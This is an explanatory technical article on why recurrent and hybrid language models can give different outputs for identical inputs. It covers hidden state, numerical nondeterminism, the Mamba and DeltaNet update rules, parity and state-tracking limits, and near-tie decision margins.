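# Why recurrent neural networks can give different outputs for the same input

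## What does it mean that the same input gives different outputs?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Its output depends on this vector as well as on the current input, so the same input can produce different outputs at different steps. This is true both of older networks, which handled speech, image captions and translation, and of related designs now used in language models. State-space models such as Mamba update the vector by a rule that is linear in it, and hybrid models combine recurrent layers with the attention layers of a transformer.

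Two equations describe any recurrent model:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$$y_t = g(h_t, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model carries forward. Training fixes the functions $f$ and $g$, which are the same at every step. A run also needs a starting state, $h_0$, which standard implementations of Mamba set to zeros. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) points out that starting from zeros amounts to having no previous context, while a different starting state acts like some earlier text the model has already processed.

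Grosse's *CSC321 Lecture 14*, a set of university slides on recurrent networks, includes a small network that just adds up its inputs. Given 2, −0.5, 1 and 1, it outputs 2, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The input 1 arrives twice in a row and gives 2.5 the first time and 3.5 the second, although the network follows the same rule both times, adding the input to the total so far.

### The parity machine

The behaviour looks stranger when the output is a category. For example, a machine with only two states can read a string of 0s and 1s and report, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

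| State before | Input | State after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even | "even" |
| even | 1 | odd | "odd" |
| odd | 0 | odd | "odd" |
| odd | 1 | even | "even" |

The second and fourth rows have the same input and opposite outputs. Grosse builds this machine as a recurrent network. Each new parity bit is the exclusive-or of the current input and the previous parity bit. One hidden unit computes the AND of that pair and another computes the OR. The output unit switches on when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off. For the first step, the network behaves as if the previous output had been 0, so the starting state is "even".

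On the input 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1, the machine outputs even, odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, even, odd, even. The input 1 occurs six times, and its output alternates between "odd" and "even". Someone who logged only the current input and output couldn't predict the output for a 1, and might reasonably suspect that the machine was partly random. Someone who also tracked the machine's state, which is a single bit, could predict every output.

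Unrolling the recurrence shows why the second observer succeeds. The first state is $h_1 = f(h_0, x_1)$, the next is $h_2 = f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2)$, and so on, so that

$$y_t = F_t(h_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_t)$$

for some fixed function $F_t$. In exact arithmetic, the same starting state and the same history give the same output every time. The apparent inconsistency comes from treating $y_t$ as a function of $x_t$ alone. A longer window on the inputs need not help either. For the parity machine, the last hundred inputs leave the answer completely open unless the observer also knows the state before them. And if the machine had started at "odd", every answer it ever gave would come out reversed.

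In many uses, the network runs in a closed loop, meaning that its inputs depend on its earlier outputs. A language model that generates text takes each word it has produced as its next input, and a controller that steers a vehicle changes what the vehicle's sensors measure next. A single changed output also changes the inputs that follow, so two runs that began with the same prompt soon receive different inputs.

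### A memory of fixed size

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, also continues the same word differently in different sentences, but it stores the past differently from a recurrent model. It keeps an entry for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a cache, and its attention layers can reread any of those entries at each step. One could call that cache a state, but it grows with the text. A recurrent model has to fold each new token into a fixed-size state. For a model like Mamba, *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches* (2026) puts that state at a few megabytes per sequence.

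*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that the state's fixed size limits what a model can copy. Suppose a model has $|S|$ possible states and must repeat a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from an alphabet of $D$. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so it can produce at most $|S|$ different outputs. There are $D^L$ possible strings, so the model copies at most a fraction $|S|/D^L$ of them correctly. If its state holds fewer than $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits, it fails on more than half.

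The bound is loose in practice. By the same paper's arithmetic, a state of only 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary. But a model may not learn to use that capacity well. In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 tokens from a hundredth as many training examples as the best recurrent model needed. The recurrent models they tested were purely recurrent ones from 2024, and hybrid models have since added back some attention layers.

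Because the state has a fixed size, two different histories may leave a recurrent model in exactly the same state, and an outsider then can't tell them apart from later outputs. Anyone with the complete transcript and the starting state can still recompute the state. But recurrent models are attractive partly because they can keep working from a few megabytes of state after the text is gone, and if a system doesn't keep the text, nobody can reconstruct which history led to a given answer.

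### Three causes of varying output

When a deployed model gives two answers to what looks like one question, the hidden state is only one suspect.

Random sampling is another source of variation, at least in language models, where it is deliberate. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities and uses a random number generator to pick a token. Users can switch this off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding).

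The third possible cause is numerical nondeterminism. Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, and on graphics processors the order of addition depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests being handled together.

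Holding two of the possible causes fixed shows whether the remaining one changes the output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reported an experiment of this kind on Qwen3-235B, a large transformer. The model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with identical history and no sampling, and produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 wrote "New York City". With arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, the model produced 1,000 identical completions.

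*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads, which would make it close to real chance. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for the forward computation of a language model, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave bit-for-bit identical results. It argues that the server is deterministic given all the requests it is handling, and that users see variation because they cannot see the other requests. The batch-invariant result supports this argument. It also suggests that numerical nondeterminism is much like the parity machine, with a variable outside the model in place of the hidden state.

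Yuan and colleagues ran four transformers under greedy decoding in 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, over 90% of answers to a set of mathematics problems differed across the 12 settings in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. On AIME'24, a set of only 30 competition problems, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is larger than many published improvements.

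The underlying errors are tiny, and they change a token only when two candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small Qwen model run alone and in a batch of 32. Sixty-two choices (0.19%) changed. In all 62, the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other, as they were in 4.3% of all the choices. No choices changed when the model was run alone twice.

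In the closed loop, these rare flips lead to different documents. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one request at a time and then under realistic server load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for the first few hundred tokens. After the first mismatch, most answers had a second almost immediately, because the changed token had become part of the input.

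### Rounding inside the hidden state

All of those measurements come from transformers. In a recurrent model, numerical error can also spread through the state, which the model rewrites at every token, so any rounding error at one step carries into the next.

Weng, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Lost in Rounding*, measured the effect on six open hybrid reasoning models and 590 mathematics problems. They changed only the format of the stored recurrent state, from 32 bits to BF16. Five of the six models then produced longer reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B was the worst affected. The number of its runs that hit the 32,768-token limit rose from 118 to 223, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.8%. Quadrupling the limit recovered about half of the loss, but many of the remaining runs were stuck repeating themselves. One model, Falcon-H1R-7B, showed no effect, which Weng and colleagues cannot explain.

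This comparison is between two fixed formats, so it is not evidence that outputs vary from run to run. It does show that errors far too small to notice in one step can matter after thousands. The cause seems to be bias. If a step changes a stored number by less than half the gap between neighbouring BF16 values, ordinary rounding discards the change, and the same can happen at the next step. Weng and colleagues tried rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero. Although randomness can itself cause inconsistency, here it brought length and accuracy back to about the 32-bit level in four of the five affected models. NVIDIA's engineers had already found the same problem with another 16-bit format. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports outputs up to 37% longer and the same remedy.

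### Not knowing the state, and being sensitive to it

People who call a recurrent model unpredictable may mean that they do not know its state, or that a very small difference in the state would change its output. Either can be true without the other.

The parity machine has only the first. An observer who does not know its state can only guess the output, but its units switch at a threshold, so an error of 0.01 in the stored bit changes nothing. Another of Grosse's networks, which computes whether the first of two input streams has the larger total, is an example of the second. Its state is the running total of the first stream minus that of the second. The output is near 1 when the first total is well ahead and near 0 when it is well behind. In his example, the difference goes from 4 to 0.5 to −0.7, and the output goes from 1.00 to 0.92 to 0.03. An error of 0.01 is harmless when the difference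 is 4 but can reverse the answer when it is 0.005, so even an observer who knows the state to two decimal places can predict the wrong answer.

To know the model's state, an operator can log it, keep the full transcript, or reset the model to a known starting state before each task. These steps don't make a near-tie any safer. A log can also be misleading if the software rounds the state when saving it.

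Sensitive networks can be made more repeatable by doing the computation the same way each time or by moving decisions away from ties. The first option works but is slower. In Thinking Machines' test, a job that took 26 seconds on standard software took 42 with order-preserving routines. Gond and colleagues found that when one request among 11 needed a reproducible answer, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%, and they propose rechecking only the requests that need reproducible answers. The second option is to train for a wider decision margin, the difference between the scores of the chosen output and its nearest rival. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cut token flips by 35% this way, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips happened at the same margins as before, so the training made flips rarer without reducing the margin needed to prevent them.

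Repeatability is also a poor test of sensitivity. With sequences of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no numerical variation at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, on the same model and hardware, about half of the score gaps shifted when the batch size was 8 or 16. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would have seen identical results without learning how close the model's decisions were to changing. Similarly, fixing the arithmetic guarantees the same output for exactly the same history, but doesn't show what happens when the history differs by one comma. In a recurrent model, the effect of that comma depends on whether the difference in state shrinks, persists or grows over the following steps. Researchers call a model chaotic when its states stay within bounds without settling into a repeating pattern, and even the tiniest difference between two states at first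 grows exponentially.

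## How does each architecture carry the past into its output?

Recurrent architectures differ mainly in their update function $f$. Whether a difference in state shrinks, persists or grows depends on $f$, which also limits what a model can keep track of.

### The tanh network and the LSTM

The simplest recurrent network updates its state by

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

and computes its output from $h_t$ with one more matrix. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the state can't grow without limit.

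With a single unit, $W = U = 1$ and $b = 0$, an input of 1 moves the state from 0 to 0.76. A second input of 1 moves it from 0.76 to 0.94. If the state had been −0.76, the same input would have moved it to 0.23. The same input shifts the state by 0.76, 0.18 or 1.00, depending on its previous value.

Because $W$ is the same at every step, the network has no simple way to keep one piece of information while discarding another. A unit that keeps 90% of a small value at each step has 35% of it left after ten steps and 0.003% after a hundred, whatever the inputs were. A network with large weights can avoid this decay by holding a unit near one end of its range, much as the parity machine's units switch fully on or off, but the unit can then store only one of two values.

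The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has explicit controls for this. It carries two vectors, a cell $c_t$ and an exposed vector $h_t$, which together make up its hidden state. In the version that is now standard, each step first computes three gates:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

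The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network then computes a candidate for the new content and updates both vectors, multiplying entry by entry where the formula has a circled dot:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added. Suppose one entry of the cell state is 3. A filler word might produce a forget gate of 0.99, an input gate of 0.02 and a candidate of 1, which changes the entry to 2.99. A word that starts a new topic might produce values of 0.05, 0.9 and −1 instead, which changes the entry to −0.75.

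The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state reaches the output. When it is near 0, the cell can hold a value for many steps without affecting the output. Two runs could hold 3 and −3 in the same cell entry and give identical outputs until a later word opens the gate. One run then outputs nearly 1 and the other nearly −1. Identical recent outputs are therefore poor evidence that two copies of a network are in the same state.

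### Mamba

Tanh networks and LSTMs are slow to train on long texts, because each step has to wait for the previous one. A linear update removes the wait. If $h_1 = A_1 h_0 + b_1$ and $h_2 = A_2 h_1 + b_2$, then

$$h_2 = (A_2 A_1) h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

which has the same form as a single step. A processor can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so work on a whole text in parallel.

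State-space models use updates of this kind. In Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, they are

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t, \qquad A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A).$$

Training fixes $A$, whose entries are negative. The layer uses the current input to compute the step size $\Delta_t$, which is positive, and the values that form $B_t$ and $C_t$. An earlier model, S4, used the same values at every step, whatever the token. Gu and Dao compared the two kinds of layer on a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among fillers. A network with S4 layers got 18.3% right, and replacing them with input-dependent layers raised this to 97.0%.

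Mamba applies its update separately to each channel (each number in the layer's input vector). For a channel with a single state entry and $A = -1$, a step size of 0.01 gives $A_t = e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99$, so the channel keeps about 99% of its old state. With a step size of 5, it keeps $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

Gu and Dao prove that this channel is a gate like those in an LSTM. Mamba computes the step size as $\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{z_t})$, where $z_t$ is a linear function of the input. It follows that $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1 + e^{z_t}) = 1 - \sigma(z_t)$. Writing $g_t$ for $\sigma(z_t)$ and setting $B = 1$, the update becomes

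$$h_t = (1 - g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t.$$

If the old state is 10 and the input is 2, a step size of 0.01 gives a new state of 9.92, and a step size of 5 gives 2.05. Because the step size depends on the input, the input affects how much of the old state is kept. Even with a step size of 0.01, only 37% of the old state is left after a hundred tokens. A real channel has several state entries that fade at different speeds. Gu and Dao start training with $A$ at −1, −2, −3 and so on, so a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the first entry, 82% of the second and 74% of the third.

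An LSTM's gates depend on its previous state, whereas Mamba's gate $g_t$ depends only on the layer's input. If two copies of one Mamba layer start in different states and then receive the same inputs, each step multiplies the gap between their states by $A_t$, which is always below 1. This doesn't apply directly to the whole model, which stacks many layers, because the input to an upper layer depends on the states of the layers below it. If two copies of the model differ in their lower layers, their upper layers soon receive different inputs.

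### The delta rule

Mamba's decay fades an entry whatever it holds. A family of models that grew out of linear attention, a cheaper approximation of the transformer's attention, can replace one stored item and leave the rest alone. Their state is a matrix $H$ that acts as a lookup table. Each token supplies a key $k_t$ (a vector of length 1), a value $v_t$ to store under that key, and a writing strength $\beta_t$. In DeltaNet the update is

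$$H_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

Rearranging it shows where the name "delta rule" comes from:

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t (v_t - H_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top.$$

The term $H_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is the value the table already holds under the key $k_t$. The layer subtracts it from the new value and adds a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference to the table under that key. Suppose the table holds 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1), and a token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value 9. With $\beta_t = 1$ the 5 becomes 9, and with $\beta_t = 0.5$ it becomes 7. The 3 doesn't change in either case. To read the table, the layer multiplies it by a query vector. A query that lies between two stored keys returns a mixture of their values.

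Gated DeltaNet, the version used in several current language models, also multiplies the old table by a decay factor between 0 and 1 at each step. It can therefore fade everything stored, as Mamba does, as well as overwrite a single item.

### Why positive multipliers fail at parity

To report parity, a model has to store one bit and flip it at every 1. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that no state-space model whose multipliers $A_t$ are all non-negative, such as standard Mamba, can do this for strings of arbitrary length in finite precision.

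The argument uses a string of only 1s. Every input is the same, so a one-number state follows $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b$ with fixed $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is below 1, the state approaches $b/(1-a)$ until rounding makes successive states identical. If $a$ is 1 or more, the state either stays constant or moves in one direction until it reaches the limit of the number format. In both cases the state eventually stops changing, but the correct answer keeps alternating between "odd" and "even". A second layer doesn't help, because its input soon becomes constant too.

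A negative multiplier solves the problem. If the digit 1 sets $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, and the digit 0 sets $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the state alternates between 0 and 1 on a string of 1s and stays the same on 0s. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to models whose matrices are not diagonal, including DeltaNet. For these models, the condition applies to the matrices' eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales particular directions. DeltaNet's matrix $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ has the eigenvalue $1 - \beta_t$ in the direction of the key and 1 in every other direction, so none is negative when $\beta_t$ is between 0 and 1.

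A model with $a = 1$ could count the 1s and leave the output function to decide whether the count is odd. Grazzi and colleagues discuss this solution, which works until the count gets too large for the number format. In 16-bit BF16, the counter sticks at 256 because 257 rounds back down. In 32-bit arithmetic, it would reach about 16.8 million. The theorem alone therefore can't explain a failure on a string of a hundred digits. At that length, the difficulty is learning the output function, which would have to approximate a curve that jumps between 0 and 1 with every count.

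The number format matters in another way. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) uses 4-bit integers, which wrap round from 15 to 0, to build a parity machine with non-negative multipliers. Its state starts at 15 and switches between 15 and 7, as happens if each 1 adds 8. Language models can't use this method because their floating-point numbers round or overflow instead of wrapping.

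Grazzi and colleagues tested whether the repair works in training. For Mamba they replaced each multiplier $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, with $2s - 1$, and for DeltaNet they doubled $\beta_t$. Both changes extend the eigenvalue range to [−1, 1] without adding computation. They trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The scores below are the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The mLSTM, which has a linear update, and the sLSTM, which has a nonlinear one, are recent variants of the LSTM.

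| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Same, with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| mLSTM | 0.087 | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
| Mamba, [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

The change takes both models from chance to perfect accuracy on parity. Mamba improves much less on modular arithmetic, in which totals wrap around at a fixed number, and Grazzi and colleagues prove a reason for this. Given a constant input, a layer with real eigenvalues eventually alternates between at most two states, but counting modulo 3 needs a cycle of three. To produce that cycle, the state has to rotate by 120 degrees at each step, which requires complex eigenvalues. DeltaNet can produce such a rotation by multiplying two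 reflections, but Mamba can't, because its matrices are real and diagonal and so are their products.

*Mamba-3* (2026) adds the rotation directly by making the state's multipliers complex numbers. In tests reported in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), it scored 100% on parity and 95% on counting modulo 3, on the same kind of scale, while Mamba-2 scored 3.9% and 0.04%. With a fixed angle of rotation, Mamba-3 scored only 4.1% on parity. This fits another theorem in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, which shows that fixed complex multipliers cannot track parity either, at least when their angles are rational. The input has to control the rotation because a 0 must leave the state unchanged.

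### Tracking order

The order of the digits doesn't affect their parity, but order does matter in a text such as "swap balls 1 and 3, swap balls 3 and 5, swap balls 4 and 2", followed by the question of where ball 5 is. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that models like S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem at arbitrary length. They also show that following a chess game written as pairs of squares, or evaluating code that swaps variables, requires solving the same problem.

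Their proof shows that the advantage of linear updates is also a limitation. Unrolling the update gives a sum of products of the matrices $A_t$. When these are diagonal, each product splits into separate multiplications of ordinary numbers, which a circuit of constant depth can do however long the text is. Most complexity theorists believe no such circuit can compose permutations of five objects, so the result depends on the unproved conjecture that the classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. It also applies to diagonal matrices with negative entries, so allowing those entries, which solves parity, does not help here. A network with a nonlinear update can compose these permutations with only one layer.

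Merrill and colleagues then trained models on three kinds of sequence, each built from 60 possible moves, and recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. At every length they tried, one layer was enough for a simple recurrent network and for a linear model whose whole matrix depended on the input. When the order of the moves mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. This happened even for a set of moves that constant-depth circuits can handle in principle, so the limit proved by the theorem is probably not the only obstacle. Still, S4 and Mamba generally needed no more layers than the transformer.

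DeltaNet falls between these groups. If its eigenvalues can go down to −1, one update can swap two items. When Grazzi and colleagues restricted the moves to swaps, a single layer with this extended range learned the task fully from sequences of 32 moves, while five layers of ordinary DeltaNet worked only slightly beyond the training length. With arbitrary permutations of five objects, every model failed before 30 moves. Using four tokens to represent each permutation gave a five-layer DeltaNet enough steps to track about 50 permutations.

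### Able to represent, able to learn

Many models that could represent an exact solution learn something else. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) studied relatives of DeltaNet that fit strings of 32 symbols but failed on longer ones. The cause was the additive term, the counterpart of $B_t x_t$, which let the models learn a shortcut that worked only at the training length. Models without the term learned the exact rule and followed it for 512 symbols. In 18 of 20 runs with the smallest adequate models, setting the term to zero after training restored exact answers without retraining, so the weights in those runs already contained the correct rule.

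Tests on short inputs can miss such failures. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), one Mamba model trained on 16-digit inputs got 99.9% of parity answers right at that length but 69.6% at 64 digits, where guessing would give about 50%. Five tanh networks stayed at 100% throughout.

How much this matters for ordinary text is less clear. Grazzi and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the wider range. DeltaNet got better at predicting code and mathematics, but did about the same or slightly worse on general text. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), the wider-range DeltaNet learned to follow variables through traces of Python sessions that printed their values only occasionally, while transformers failed even with frequent printing. But these programs only shuffled variables. If some steps were random or hidden, exact tracking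 would need a nonlinear rescaling of the state, which linear models lack. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) describes a language model that could have learned negative eigenvalues but did not, which suggests that they help little with ordinary text.

### What sentiment networks store

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied what networks store in practice by training four architectures, including the tanh network and the LSTM, to label reviews as positive or negative. They then searched for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, in this case at zero. The search starts from a state the network visits in normal use and adjusts it until one more update hardly changes it.

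For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the search found about 500 such points, which lay along a single curve. A state's position on the curve corresponded to the network's current prediction. Words like "amazing" moved the state towards the positive end, words like "horrible" moved it towards the negative end, and neutral words barely moved it. In effect, the network kept a running total, like Grosse's adding network, so one "delicious" could make the prediction positive for a balanced review but leave it negative for a scathing one.

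The total fades very slowly. Near a fixed point the update is almost linear, and a disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks to $|\lambda|^k$ of its size after $k$ words. Its time constant, the number of words it takes to fall to 37%, is $1/|\ln|\lambda||$. The slowest direction ran along the curve and had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words. The next two had time constants of about 100 words, and the average review was 175 words long. Most other directions faded much faster, so little else about the opening words could affect the output.

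The linear approximation is only accurate locally. Its error was around 10% per step and built up over a document, so the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the real one. The curve appeared in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset. One exception was the tanh network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes later findings that the line becomes a triangle for tasks with three categories and a higher-dimensional equivalent for tasks with more.

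A running total cannot explain how a network reads "not bad", where one word changes the effect of the next. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied a GRU, a gated network similar to the LSTM, and found that shuffling the words of each review lowered its accuracy by about 4%. The word "not" pushes the network's state off the line, to a region where the update responds differently to the next word. Positive words then raise the score less or lower it, and negative words raise it. After "extremely", both kinds of word have a stronger effect. The state drifts back to the line over the next five to ten words, so the modifier's effect fades.

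Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation in these sideways movements. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed those directions from the state at every step, the network stopped responding to modifiers but still added up positive and negative words. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it shows that the network uses those directions.

The starting state had a similar effect. Training had placed it far from the line, at a point where it acted like the word "extremely", so opening words counted for more. Removing this effect lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Closing words also counted for more, because a word's influence on the score starts high and takes about 50 words to settle. So the effect of a single "awesome" depends on its place in the review as well as on the word before it.

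Maheswaranathan and Sussillo checked this account by building it into a much simpler model that adds up a fixed score for each word. On Yelp reviews, including the effects of modifiers and the special weight of a review's opening and ending raised that model's accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. On a set of film reviews, the GRU barely beat the plain word-scoring model, so the benefit of context varies with the data. Modifiers had little effect on the tanh network, which scored "not awesome" much like "awesome".

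These experiments predate Mamba, and their explanation of "not" relies on a nonlinear update. In a single Mamba layer, the term that "good" adds to the state does not depend on the previous state. Mamba has to combine "not" and "good" before the update, either in a lower layer or in the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens.

### Hybrid models in 2026

Many recurrent language models now in use are hybrids, which usually alternate several recurrent layers with one attention layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes an open model of 7 billion parameters in which Gated DeltaNet, with negative eigenvalues allowed, replaces attention in 75% of the layers. Each Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 550,000 numbers per sequence.

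Qwen3.5-0.8B has the same proportion, with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers out of 24, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). Falcon-H1-0.5B has no such proportion because each of its 36 blocks runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) lists models from NVIDIA and the Kimi team among those that alternate layers. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) mentions a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and a higher proportion, 87.5%, or seven linear-attention layers for every attention layer. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 72 hybrids that found the best ratio was between 3:1 and 6:1.

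*Olmo Hybrid* proves that a hybrid can express more than either kind of layer alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that part of this proof depends on an unproven conjecture, and gives its own separation result that does not.

A hybrid stores the past in an attention cache and a recurrent state, which seem to carry different information. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 read a text, deleted either the cache or the recurrent state, and asked the models to answer from what was left. With only the cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact facts, while with only the recurrent state they retrieved none. However, the recurrent state alone preserved the language of the answer 70% to 80% of the time,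 compared with 1% for the cache alone.

Afendulev and colleagues then paired the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. The model's answer gave the fact from the first text in the language of the second. Changing the recurrent state can therefore change the language of a hybrid's reply even when the prompt and cache stay the same.

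## How can a small difference in state reverse a decision?

In one experiment, replacing a hybrid model's entire recurrent state with the state from another text could change the language of its answer. A much smaller difference, in the seventh decimal place, can sometimes reverse an output too. Two options may be almost tied, or the state may lie close to a boundary between two kinds of lasting behaviour. The update may also enlarge small differences exponentially until they are big enough to change the output.

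### Near-ties

To choose among options, a typical model computes a score $s_i = w_i \cdot h + c_i$ for each option $i$ and picks the highest. Training sets the vectors $w_i$ and the constants $c_i$. If option $a$ wins and $b$ comes second, the decision margin is

$$m = s_a - s_b = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h + (c_a - c_b).$$

When the state changes by $\delta h$, the margin becomes $m - (w_b - w_a) \cdot \delta h$. The choice flips from $a$ to $b$ when this is negative, that is, when

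$$(w_b - w_a) \cdot \delta h > m.$$

With more than two options, the model abandons $a$ as soon as any rival passes this test.

Whether a change in the state reverses the decision depends on the change's direction as well as its size. Suppose $w_a = (1, 0)$, $w_b = (0, 1)$, both constants are zero and the state is (0.51, 0.50), so that $a$ wins by a margin of $m = 0.01$. Adding (−0.01, 0.01) to the state makes $b$ the winner. Adding (5, 5) raises both scores equally, so $a$ still wins. The smallest change that can flip the choice has length $m / \lVert w_b - w_a \rVert$, which is about 0.007 here.

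Whether a margin is wide enough also depends on how large the disturbances are. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times wider, but it also multiplies the effect of $\delta h$ by ten. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tried this on transformers that gave different outputs in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. The scaling had no effect on how often the outputs agreed, as expected from the inequality.

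In the same study, a 1.1-billion-parameter model answered 100 mathematics problems in each format, and 59 of the answers diverged. In 30 of these, the top two scores were exactly tied in BF16 where the answers diverged. For the answers that agreed, the median margin at matched points was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the steps that flipped from those that didn't. In a transformer, $h$ is the vector leaving the last layer rather than a state carried between steps, but the final choice works the same way.

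The inequality also roughly predicts how often flips should happen. If margins are spread evenly near zero, a disturbance eight times as large should flip about eight times as many choices. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching caused a disturbance eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16. Among 32,640 choices, they counted 320 flips in BF16 and 45 in FP16, a ratio of about seven. They found no flips with 32-bit numbers.

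In a recurrent model, $\delta h$ can build up from many smaller errors. A linear layer that keeps a fraction $a$ of its state at each step also keeps that fraction of any old error and adds a new one. If every new error is $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the total approaches $\varepsilon/(1-a)$, which is $10\varepsilon$ for $a = 0.9$ and $100\varepsilon$ for $a = 0.99$. If the errors have random signs, the typical total is only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-a^2}$, or about $7\varepsilon$ for $a = 0.99$. *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in hybrids, where fast-decaying parts of the state lose their errors and slow-decaying parts accumulate them. The gap between $100\varepsilon$ and $7\varepsilon$ is consistent with the benefit of random rounding in *Nemotron 3 Super*.

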